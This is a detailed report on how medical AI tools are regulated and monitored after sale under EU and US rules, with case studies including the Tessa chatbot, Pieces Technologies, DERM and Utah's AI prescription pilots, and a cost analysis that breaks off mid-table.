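The EU has two sets of rules for updates, and they treat planned changes differently. Under the MDR, a significant change to a certified device can require a new assessment. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires one, but Article 43(4) exempts changes that the maker defined in its first assessment and described in its technical documentation. This exemption is a rough counterpart to the US plan, and the MDR has no equivalent. If the mole company planned its retraining in advance, the update could be exempt under the AI Act but still need approval from the company's notified body under the MDR.

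*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. The EU's guidance on significant changes offers little help, because it covers only older products still sold under pre-MDR certificates.

The Commission's proposed reform would add change control plans to the MDR. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for Philips, welcome this but note that the plans cover only changes a maker can foresee when applying. They add that, in American makers' experience, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

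Products on sale before August 2028 stay exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Such a product will not have had an AI Act assessment in which to register planned changes, so Article 43(4) probably won't cover its first retraining after that date. If the mole company knows its model needs retraining, it has a good reason to retrain it before August 2028.

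## Tools built on general-purpose language models

The mole company decides when to retrain its model. A vendor that builds on a foundation model has less control, because the model's owner can change or withdraw it.

Suppose an eight-person company sells a chatbot for patients recovering at home after abdominal surgery. Six clinics use it, and patients start 6,000 conversations a month. The company wrote the chatbot's instructions, added the clinics' leaflets and designed the screens, but the answers come from a language model running on a much larger company's servers. The chatbot answers questions about painkillers and wound care, tells patients when to call the clinic or an ambulance, and writes a summary of each conversation for the nurse.

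### Why the usual checks don't fit

Most monitoring methods need a fixed list of inputs and a score, and the chatbot has neither. One patient writes that her calf feels tight and hot, which could mean a blood clot. Another asks in Spanish whether he can take his wife's antibiotics. The company can't sort these messages into score bands and compare them with last month's. It also can't test every possible message before launch. According to MedTech Dive, FDA accepts that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

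The answers also vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same question can get a good answer once and a bad one later. Suppose the company keeps 100 urgent test questions, and the chatbot always gets 90 of them right and gets the other ten right half the time. Its score would average 95, but a single run could score anywhere from 92 to 98 with no change in the product. Asking each question ten times would show which ones are unreliable.

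The risk of a dangerous error grows with each answer in a conversation. If each answer has a 1% chance of being dangerously wrong, and the errors are independent, a conversation with eight answers has nearly an 8% chance of containing at least one such error. Conversations can also shift gradually from general information to instructions for the patient, which concerns FDA, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

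A single accuracy figure is of little use for judging a product with several jobs. If one conversation in 100 involves a possible clot, a chatbot that misses every clot but handles everything else perfectly is right 99% of the time. The summary for the nurse can also be wrong even when the chatbot handles the conversation correctly. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, gives the example of a summary that includes a false diagnosis nobody had discussed.

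Many questions have no single right answer to check against. For example, two good surgeons may disagree about when a patient can drive. FDA has suggested that such answers could be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains.

### Tessa's upgrade

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis wrote its answers in advance, and the software chose among them. In a randomized trial of 700 women, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The National Eating Disorders Association offered Tessa to the public, and a small company called Cass ran it.

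In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within about a day. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Rauws said the contract allowed the change, but the association said it had not known about it.

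The trial had tested a product that could only give answers the researchers had written, so its results did not apply to the upgraded one. Someone could probably have found the problem in an afternoon, without medical records or confirmed diagnoses, by asking the chatbot 20 stored questions, including "How do I lose weight?" The association said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before the complaint and that it had seen nothing similar, but the weight of that statement depends on how many of the conversations anyone had read.

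Cass made this change itself, but a foundation model's owner can cause the same kind of problem for a vendor that has changed nothing. The vendor and its customers may then both be unaware of the problem.

### Fixed versions and repeat tests

The company's first protection is to fix the version of the foundation model it uses. Suppliers often sell dated versions that stay the same until retired. A contract can specify the version and how much notice the supplier must give before withdrawing it. FDA has asked which contract terms and technical controls work best for detecting changes to outside models, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An eight-person company will usually need to accept the supplier's standard terms, so it should expect to have to change models from time to time.

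A chatbot's answers can change even when the version of its underlying model stays the same. A clinic may upload a new leaflet, an engineer may reword the instructions, or the model's supplier may adjust a safety filter that makes the chatbot refuse questions about opioids. The company should store the model version, the instructions and any leaflet the chatbot retrieved with every answer. Otherwise it won't be able to work out later why a patient got bad advice.

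The second protection is to rerun a stored set of questions after every change, and also on a schedule in case something has changed without notice. Innolitics proposed nightly reruns to FDA in 2024 for this reason. Unlike makers of scan-reading tools, the small company doesn't have to wait for patients. It can ask the chatbot each of its 100 urgent questions five times overnight. If the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 90%, the company will see it the next morning, because the drop is at least five times the usual night-to-night variation. The brain-bleed company would need 253 confirmed bleeds to detect the same drop.

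The test covers only its stored questions, so if surgeons start prescribing a new blood thinner, it won't check the tool's answers to patients' questions about the drug. Public question sets are also less reliable because the foundation model may have been trained on the answers. The company should therefore write its own questions, keep them private and add new ones from real conversations.

Testing a chatbot with stored questions also leaves out the patient's part in the conversation. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally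 would. Some left out important symptoms, and others ignored good suggestions. A chatbot could therefore pass its test every night for a year and still fail patients who describe their symptoms vaguely, such as by calling the pain from a clot "a bit of cramp".

### Reading a sample of conversations

Only real conversations show how patients describe their symptoms. A nurse who spends four minutes on each conversation can read a random sample of 100 in just under seven hours a month. If 1% of all conversations contain a dangerous answer, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of them. If the rate is one in 2,000, a tool that handles 6,000 conversations a month will have about three with a dangerous answer, and there is about a 5% chance that the sample includes any of them.

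A random sample is still useful because it gives an unbiased estimate of common faults, such as a confusing tone, missing details in summaries or needless trips to the emergency department. FDA is considering errors in both directions. Sending too few patients for care can delay treatment, while sending too many wastes resources, worries patients and eventually makes them trust the tool less (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). A chatbot that told everyone to call an ambulance would miss no clots, so counting only missed emergencies would not detect the second kind of error.

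The sample should also include conversations that patients abandoned, since someone who gave up halfway may have needed help most. Reading them raises the same privacy problem as reading charts. The clinic's staff can read them, or the company can remove names first, though patients often include identifying details in their messages.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can read all 6,000 conversations and mark the ones that look dangerous. Suppose 60 are dangerous, and the model catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. It would mark 345 conversations, of which 48 are dangerous. A nurse would need 23 hours to read all 345, but would find only three or four dangerous conversations in a random sample of the same size.

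The judge marked 5.8% of conversations, though only 1% contained errors. The company can correct the estimated error rate by having a nurse check some marked and some unmarked conversations. But it will learn little about the 12 errors the judge missed, because they are spread among 5,655 unmarked conversations.

Researchers have compared model judges with clinicians on several tasks:

- Croxford and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges*, had models score summaries of patient records. The best judge reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with physicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It took about 22 seconds per summary.
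- Bedi and colleagues (2025) used a jury of models in *MedHELM*, a broad test of medical tasks. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on the same kind of scale. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43.
- Chung and colleagues (2025) built *VeriFact*, which checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. It agreed with the clinicians' settled verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while an individual clinician agreed with it on 88.5%.

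Language-model judges do best on narrow tasks where they can check against something, like a record or a detailed scoring sheet. On open-ended medical answers, a jury of models can agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, but that agreement is only moderate. These agreement scores are also averages over mostly ordinary text. A judge could score well by ranking good and mediocre summaries correctly and still miss the one answer in 2,000 that tells a patient with a blood clot to rest in bed. A vendor should test its judge on at least a few dozen planted dangerous answers before relying on it.

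The judge also needs its own version control, since its owner can update it too. It should not run on the same foundation model as the chatbot, because the two would probably make the same mistakes. In FDA's view, an expert who grades a device's answers should be independent of both the device company and the model's developer, even when the "expert" is a language model.

FDA is paying Cognita Imaging to test whether a group of language models can evaluate radiology reports. According to Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, the 18-month contract began on June 22, 2026 and covers about one million patient exams. Radiologists wrote some of the reports and AI wrote others. Several models will grade each report, and the system will compare their grades to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. Radiologists will review the reports with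 the largest disagreements and decide whether the drafting model or the grading models were wrong. Cognita will also compare results across patient groups, care settings, scanner makers and rare conditions.

The method's main advantage is that it can cover far more exams than the usual study, in which radiologists read the same few hundred cases. A finding that appears in one exam in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in a million exams but probably not at all in 300. At $1.29 per exam, a small company might also be able to afford the method.

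If all the jury's models miss the same subtle error, the report never reaches a radiologist, so the study also needs radiologists to check a random sample of reports on which the jury agreed. Cognita also has a commercial interest in a lenient jury, because it belongs to the Radiology Partners group and a Radiology Partners subsidiary is developing a generative tool that drafts chest X-ray reports. The contract runs until December 2027, so other vendors can't count on its results before then.

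### Pieces Technologies and errors in notes

Hospitals that buy a language-model tool often have only the vendor's accuracy figure to judge it by. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized hospital patients' conditions for staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement over claims that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals.

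Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing. For five years, it must explain what any such figures it advertises mean and how it calculates them, or hire an independent auditor to check them. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The settlement didn't establish the true rate.

To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At four minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. A language model could do the reading, but the measured error rate would then depend on how often the model misses severe errors. A buyer who sees such a claim should ask how many summaries a clinician read.

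The definition of an error also matters. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) provides the kind of count that buyers need. Some of the team worked for Tortus, a small British maker of note-writing software. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes and found that 191 (1.47%) contained something the consultation did not support. They rated 84 of these as major, meaning the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, though most of these omissions were minor.

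The 84 major errors could have been in as many as 84 of the 450 notes, or 19%. That figure overstates the risk of the finished product, because the team was testing 18 setups and found that better instructions reduced major errors. A vendor can quote errors per sentence, per note or per "severe" event. These figures can all sound honest yet differ widely, and the rate per sentence will nearly always look better than the rate per note.

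Some errors occur before the language model writes anything. Whisper, a speech-to-text model from OpenAI, sometimes inserts words during silences. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that roughly 1% of the transcripts tested contained whole phrases nobody had said, and 38% of those phrases were harmful, for example because they described violence. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, which sells a note-writing tool built on Whisper, erased the original recordings for data safety reasons.

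Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, but it leaves reviewers with only a transcript to check the note against, and the transcript may contain the same fabricated text. A vendor could instead ask patients' permission to keep a random 1% of recordings for 30 days and have a clinician check the corresponding notes against the audio.

### Which generative tools FDA reviews

FDA told MedTech Dive that it had not yet authorized any generative device, but the consultancy Innolitics disagrees in one case. UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits, got 510(k) clearance in December 2025 for a product that Innolitics says uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics also describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. If the language model only handles the conversation and ordinary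 rules determine the decisions, FDA could reasonably not count the device as generative. That design would also make the product easier to monitor, because the company could test the rules exhaustively and check separately whether the model interpreted the patient correctly.

Several products have FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not permit sale. They include report-drafting tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary, a pathology tool from Modella AI and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a chatbot for patients from RecovryAI. An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real use without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

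Most generative tools in use, including most software that only drafts notes, are outside FDA's device oversight. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that gives users wellness advice and said the feature needed no application. General chatbots such as ChatGPT don't fall under FDA's device rules, although many people ask them about their health. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most companies are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the test case.

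The surgery chatbot advises patients directly, so it is probably a medical device, whatever its maker calls it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to reconsider if they have assumed they are outside FDA's reach. It mentions patient apps that are labeled educational, and note-writing tools that also produce clinical content.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

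On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes.

The paper rates each function on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, in four steps from neutral information, through information that directs the user to do something, to action that a clinician supervises and finally to fully autonomous action. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. FDA's examples show how the two combine:

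| | Milder consequences | Graver consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives information | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Software takes action | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke |

The surgery chatbot's advice on showering would fall in the first box, but its advice on a hot, swollen calf would fall near the chest pain example. In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the calf advice less directive. The agency may also rate tools for patients as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

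The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but objects that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on them. The Chamber asks for worked examples and warns that sharp lines between boxes on the grid would lead companies to design around them. It also argues that a patient tool that prepares someone for a later appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing a dose today. That is right, and the scales can accommodate it. Covington's lawyers note that FDA has not said how much evidence or monitoring each part of the grid would require, which is a bigger gap for a small vendor.

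Before sale, a company would first test the finished product on questions covering clinical knowledge, safety, consistency and performance in different patient groups, and then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The foundation model's own test scores would not be enough. After sale, FDA describes three kinds of monitoring:

- The company repeats the tests from before sale and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance.
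- Clinicians regularly review a sample of real questions and answers.
- The company looks for declines caused by changes in its patients, its data or the underlying model.

The surgery chatbot's maker could do all three with the methods above. FDA also asks whether software agents could do part of the supervision. It is considering what to require when the foundation model's owner changes the model, from a note in the tool maker's quality records to FDA's permission before the change takes effect. Requiring permission first would be unworkable for a company whose supplier retires a model on 60 days' notice, unless FDA had already agreed to a change plan.

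FDA's proposed "device master file" would let a foundation model's owner give the agency confidential information about the model, including its training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. A device company could refer to the file in its application, with the owner's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it to how a maker of gel capsules can give FDA its recipe without sharing it with the drug companies that use the capsules. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its product is safe.

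The file would help the chatbot's maker more with its application than with monitoring, because FDA would see the details and the maker would not. The commitments to announce updates would help with monitoring if they covered every customer. But the scheme is voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that model owners have little incentive to disclose. Hospitals and small vendors are a minor part of a large AI company's business.

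### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterward

The paper's most contested idea, which FDA is considering, is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitors it more closely after sale.

Innolitics, a consultancy, makes the fullest case for FDA to shift part of the burden of evidence from before sale to after it. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that a start-up has to pay for the study before earning anything. It also argues that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted, and that a responsible company would do it anyway. Innolitics is paid to build test systems and prepare applications, so it would benefit from the change, but its argument is sound for rare errors. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 2,000, a study of 1,000 conversations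 before sale has only a 39% chance of including even one.

After sale, though, the same error reaches 36 patients a year. A nurse who reads 100 random conversations a month has a 45% chance of finding at least one case in a year. The trade would therefore replace a study that would probably miss the error with monitoring that might also miss it, while patients were using the product. It makes sense only if the monitoring is much more thorough than a monthly sample. For example, a tested judge could read every conversation, and a clinician could check everything the judge marks.

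Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist who writes for a law firm's blog, doubts that FDA would make the trade. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the agency has accepted the principle for other devices in written guidance but has been reluctant to apply it. The quality rules are another obstacle, because they require a company to recheck a released product when its design changes, but a language-model tool can get worse without any change by its maker. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered FDA to report on whether it needs such powers to oversee AI devices after deployment.

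FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. The hospital association AHA (2025) had already told FDA that existing device rules don't fully account for hallucinations and drift. Under the trade, the remaining uncertainty would be resolved in hospitals, which helps explain why they want developers to answer for it.

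The device makers' association AdvaMed argued after an FDA advisory meeting in 2024 that the agency's existing powers were sufficient to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the routes to market updated (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). If AdvaMed is right, FDA could start attaching monitoring requirements to each type of device now, but those requirements could be as vague as the ones for sepsis software.

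People outside the industry mostly welcome more monitoring but don't see it as a reason to require less before sale. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose. Owens thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working and said that this is "not always happening". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. Requiring less before sale in exchange for more monitoring would not affect those products, because their makers never apply to FDA.

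If FDA does accept the trade, it could write specific monitoring conditions into the authorization. For the surgery chatbot, FDA might require a clinician to read a minimum number of conversations each month and the company to test the judge on planted errors. The company might also have to switch the chatbot off if dangerous answers reached a set rate, and the authorization might expire if the company didn't send FDA the results. An eight-person company could plan for these conditions more easily than for a vague promise to monitor.

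Formal rules may be years away. Covington's lawyers note that FDA's policy on other AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and that the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, FDA set policy through individual decisions, including the first plans for changing a device after authorization, in 2020. The monitoring terms for the first authorized chatbot built on a general-purpose model may therefore become the terms for later ones, as Prenosis's did for sepsis software.

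## Who does the monitoring and what a small vendor can afford

Even if FDA wrote exact monitoring conditions into an authorization, someone would still need time to match flags with diagnoses and read the sampled conversations. Five parties could do some of this work:

| Monitor | What it can see | Main cost | What it gains from finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Inputs, scores and versions at every customer | Analysts' time, spread over few sales | A better product, but also reports to file |
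| Hospital | Diagnoses and staff habits at one site | Staff time taken from other work | Safer care |
| Record-system supplier | Any scores and outcomes stored in its records | Low, since the data are already there | Little, unless it sells a rival tool |
| Shared registry | Results from several hospitals and vendors | Data connections and analysts | Proof that it is worth joining |
| Regulator | Applications, harm reports and studies it pays for | Public money | Fewer injuries, but questions about why it authorized the tool |

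Checking a tool's accuracy requires both the vendor's scores and the hospital's diagnoses. The hospital's record-system supplier often has both already, which makes it the cheapest monitor, but it may also be a competitor. Epic, for example, supplies record systems and sells its own sepsis model, so if it reported a fault in a start-up's sepsis tool, the start-up could fairly ask whether anyone independent had checked the finding.

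Makers and hospitals each want the other to do more. In comments to FDA that MedTech Dive reported, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may need no monitoring after sale because they don't change by themselves. But Hospital A's scanner lowered the sensitivity of a locked model. The American College of Surgeons supported monitoring but wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do it.

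### Which hospitals check their tools

The best figures on how US hospitals check predictive models come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey. Nong and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and of those, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that checks were more common at hospitals with higher profit margins, members of larger health systems and hospitals that built their own models.

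A year later, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 82% of the hospitals using such models checked accuracy, 74% checked bias and 79% did some monitoring after launch. Most of the apparent jump comes from how the checks were counted. The 82% includes hospitals that checked only a few of their models. In the 2023 data, 80% had checked at least a few and 63% had checked all or most, so the 61% from Nong and colleagues probably reflects the stricter count. The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%.

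The stricter count also shows the gap between hospitals:

| Hospitals that check all or most of their models (2024) | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the market-leading record system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using another record system | 52% | 45% | 49% |

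In one year, the share of independent hospitals that checked their AI tools for accuracy fell slightly, from 44% to 41%, while the share among hospitals in health systems rose from 66% to 76%.

These numbers are probably higher than small vendors can expect. The hospitals described their own practice, and only 51% of those invited replied. The question also covered checks on data from "your hospital or health system", so a 20-bed hospital could answer yes because its parent company had run a check in another city. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after launch. The survey covered only models that show their results in the patient record or in an app opened from it, which leaves out many scan-reading tools.

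Responsibility inside a hospital is often shared too. In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or committee was accountable for evaluating models, and IT staff were accountable in only 41%. A vendor that notices something strange in its input data may need a week to find out whom to tell.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. It advises hospitals to name the people in charge of AI, assess risk and bias, keep monitoring quality after launch, and report safety events confidentially. It also recommends monitoring riskier tools more closely. The guidance is voluntary and provides no funding. A hospital that already had an AI committee could adopt most of it quickly, but an independent hospital without an analyst would have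 to take on more new work with its existing staff.

### Skin Analytics

Skin Analytics, a London company, has published enough to show what monitoring by a vendor can look like. It sells DERM, which assesses close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes DERM's use at two English hospital trusts between July 2021 and October 2022. Patients whose family doctor suspected skin cancer had their lesions photographed at a clinic. If DERM rated every lesion benign, the patient could leave the urgent cancer pathway. Everyone else went on to a hospital dermatologist.

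Skin Analytics had a dermatologist review, within 48 hours, each case that DERM marked for discharge. The dermatologist could overrule the software. DERM marked 3,344 cases for discharge, and the dermatologists sent 1,317 of them (39%) on to the hospital. Of those, 12 turned out to be skin cancer. All 12 had been assessed by the first version of the software, which the company replaced in April 2022.

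At five minutes a case, the second reading would have taken about 280 hours over 16 months, or 23 hours for each cancer found. The hospitals also had to do 1,305 extra reviews that found no cancer. Reading a random 10% of the discharges would have taken 28 hours and probably found one of the 12 cancers.

The company also had data that most vendors lack, because it had access to the hospitals' biopsy results and 96.7% of patients agreed to let it use their data for research. A total of 8,571 lesions had a final diagnosis. The second version caught all 76 melanomas among its share of these, but by the 3/n rule it could still have been missing nearly 4%. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives a sensitivity of 97% on 1,889 melanomas between December 2023 and November 2025, against a target of 95%. The two results are compatible, because a tool that catches 97% of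 melanomas would catch 76 out of 76 about one time in ten.

The monitoring had weak spots:

- The dermatologists agreed with 2,027 discharges, and nobody biopsied those lesions. The company looked for patients who came back to the same pathway with cancer and found none, but a patient who had moved away would not appear.
- Staff had recorded no skin type for 44% of the lesions. Only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from patients with the two darkest skin types, and none of those was a melanoma.
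- The company paid for the study, analyzed the data and decided whether to publish.
- The later table combines all hospitals over two years, so a decline at one of them would hardly show.

In a commentary, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out that the algorithm changed partway through. Each version therefore has less evidence behind it than the total suggests.

Others have filled some of the gaps in monitoring. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that DERM, an AI tool for assessing skin lesions, had a sensitivity of 95.3% in its first three months at a hospital in north-west England, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, from England's health technology assessor, NICE, requires regular monitoring of DERM and a professional's review for people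 with black or brown skin. NICE allows DERM's use only while evidence is being collected, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep collecting it.

The mole company could copy the second reading and the quarterly reports to customers that Thomas and colleagues recommend. Getting comparable biopsy data would be harder, because DERM worked inside two hospital trusts that diagnose the cancers themselves. The mole company's customers are thirty family practices, whose patients may have their biopsies at a dozen hospitals that have no contract with it.

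### Utah's acne prescriptions

Doctors can also review a large share of cases at first and fewer later. In October 2026 Utah allowed Nolla Health to let its software write first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
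2. Up to the 500th patient, the software prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a question that the software passed on to a doctor.

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

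Suppose Nolla writes 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and stays in it for nine months. For each stage, the table gives the chance that the reviewing physician finds at least one bad prescription, assuming the physician recognizes any that are reviewed.

| True rate of bad prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | Nine months of 10% samples | Bad prescriptions in those nine months |
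|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 450 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 98% | Nearly 100% | 90 |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 55% | 83% | 18 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 4 or 5 |

The first stage protects patients well because physicians stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, but it can measure only common errors. The second stage gives better measurements but less protection, since a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week before the error is found. In the third stage, a 10% sample will miss nine errors for each one it finds.

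The 95% threshold is a rough test. With 100 patients, software whose true rate of agreement was 90% would have only about a 6% chance of passing. At 93% it would pass 29% of the time, and at exactly 95% it would fail 38% of the time. The condition on adverse events shows less. Serious harm from acne creams is rare, so 500 patients would probably have none even if the software performed poorly.

Checking whether the software and a physician agree also misses errors they share, because both work from the same questionnaire and face scan. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy. If a patient leaves out that she is pregnant and the software recommends one of these creams, the physician will approve it.

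Utah had already started a similar pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by drug class is the better design, because a fault that affects only blood thinners could go unnoticed among hundreds of correct allergy renewals if all drugs were counted together. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

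*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, and a 10% sample does nothing for the other 90% of patients. But continuous review would remove most of the saving. Nolla advertises its service from $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour and takes five minutes, one review costs $12.50, or two and a half months of fees. Reviewing a 10% sample costs an average of $1.25 per prescription. For a mild treatment like acne cream, sampling seems a reasonable compromise to keep access cheap, provided the state decides beforehand what error rate would end the pilot. A 10% sample would be much harder to defend for drugs that can kill.

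### What the contract has to settle

No law gives a small vendor the hospital's outcome data, so monitoring depends largely on what the two sides sign. Four terms matter most.

The first is outcome data. Thomas and colleagues advise makers to decide before launch which diagnoses count, where they come from and how often results go out. For the brain-bleed company, a workable clause would require each hospital to send the same four monthly counts as in federated evaluation. A vague clause such as "The parties will cooperate on quality" would not get the company any data once its contact at the hospital changes jobs.

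The contract should also specify who stores the scores and version records, and for how long. Researchers lost part of their trial of a monitoring platform because data at one NHS trust were deleted after 30 days.

The vendor should also tell the hospital about new versions and thresholds, and the hospital should tell the vendor about new scanners, laboratory tests and label names. Hospitals rarely think to do this. A two-line email from hospital B before its technician renamed the head scans would have prevented the flags from stopping.

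The last term covers who has the power to switch the tool off. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, told buyers to settle this before they install a device. The article distinguishes between overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back. For the triage tool, a night-shift radiologist could override it for one patient and the head of radiology could suspend it, but bringing it back should require evidence from the vendor that the fault is gone.

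Utah's contract with Nolla shows how much a strong buyer can demand. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. Nolla may share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors, and every party must sign any change to the safety protocol. The state could get these terms because Nolla can't operate without its permission. A community hospital buying a $40,000 product has less leverage over a large supplier, but probably a good deal over a start-up that needs its third customer.

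US anti-kickback law restricts payments to customers that bill federal health programs, so a vendor that wants to pay a hospital for data or its analysts' time should get legal advice first.

### What monitoring costs

Vendors don't publish what they spend on monitoring, and most available figures measure something else. Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* estimates that DERM saves £86 per case, which is the value of the tool rather than the cost of monitoring it. If the second-reading dermatologists cost £100 an hour, their 280 hours come to £28,000, or roughly £2 for each of the 14,500 cases at the two trusts. Including the matching of biopsy results and the hospitals' extra reviews might multiply that several times and still leave it well below £86. However, the company pays for the second reading, while the savings go to the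 health service.

Checking all 18,000 scans a year from the brain-bleed company's three hospitals would cost about $23,000 at $1.29 per exam, the price implied by the Cognita Imaging contract that Pennic reported. A company with so few scans would probably pay more per scan than a research project with a million.

A rough budget in working hours may be more useful. The figures below are assumptions for the brain-bleed company, whose customers each take 500 head scans a month.

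| Task | Vendor, fixed hours a year | Vendor, hours per hospital | Hospital's own hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the daily counts and charts | 150 | 0 | 5 |
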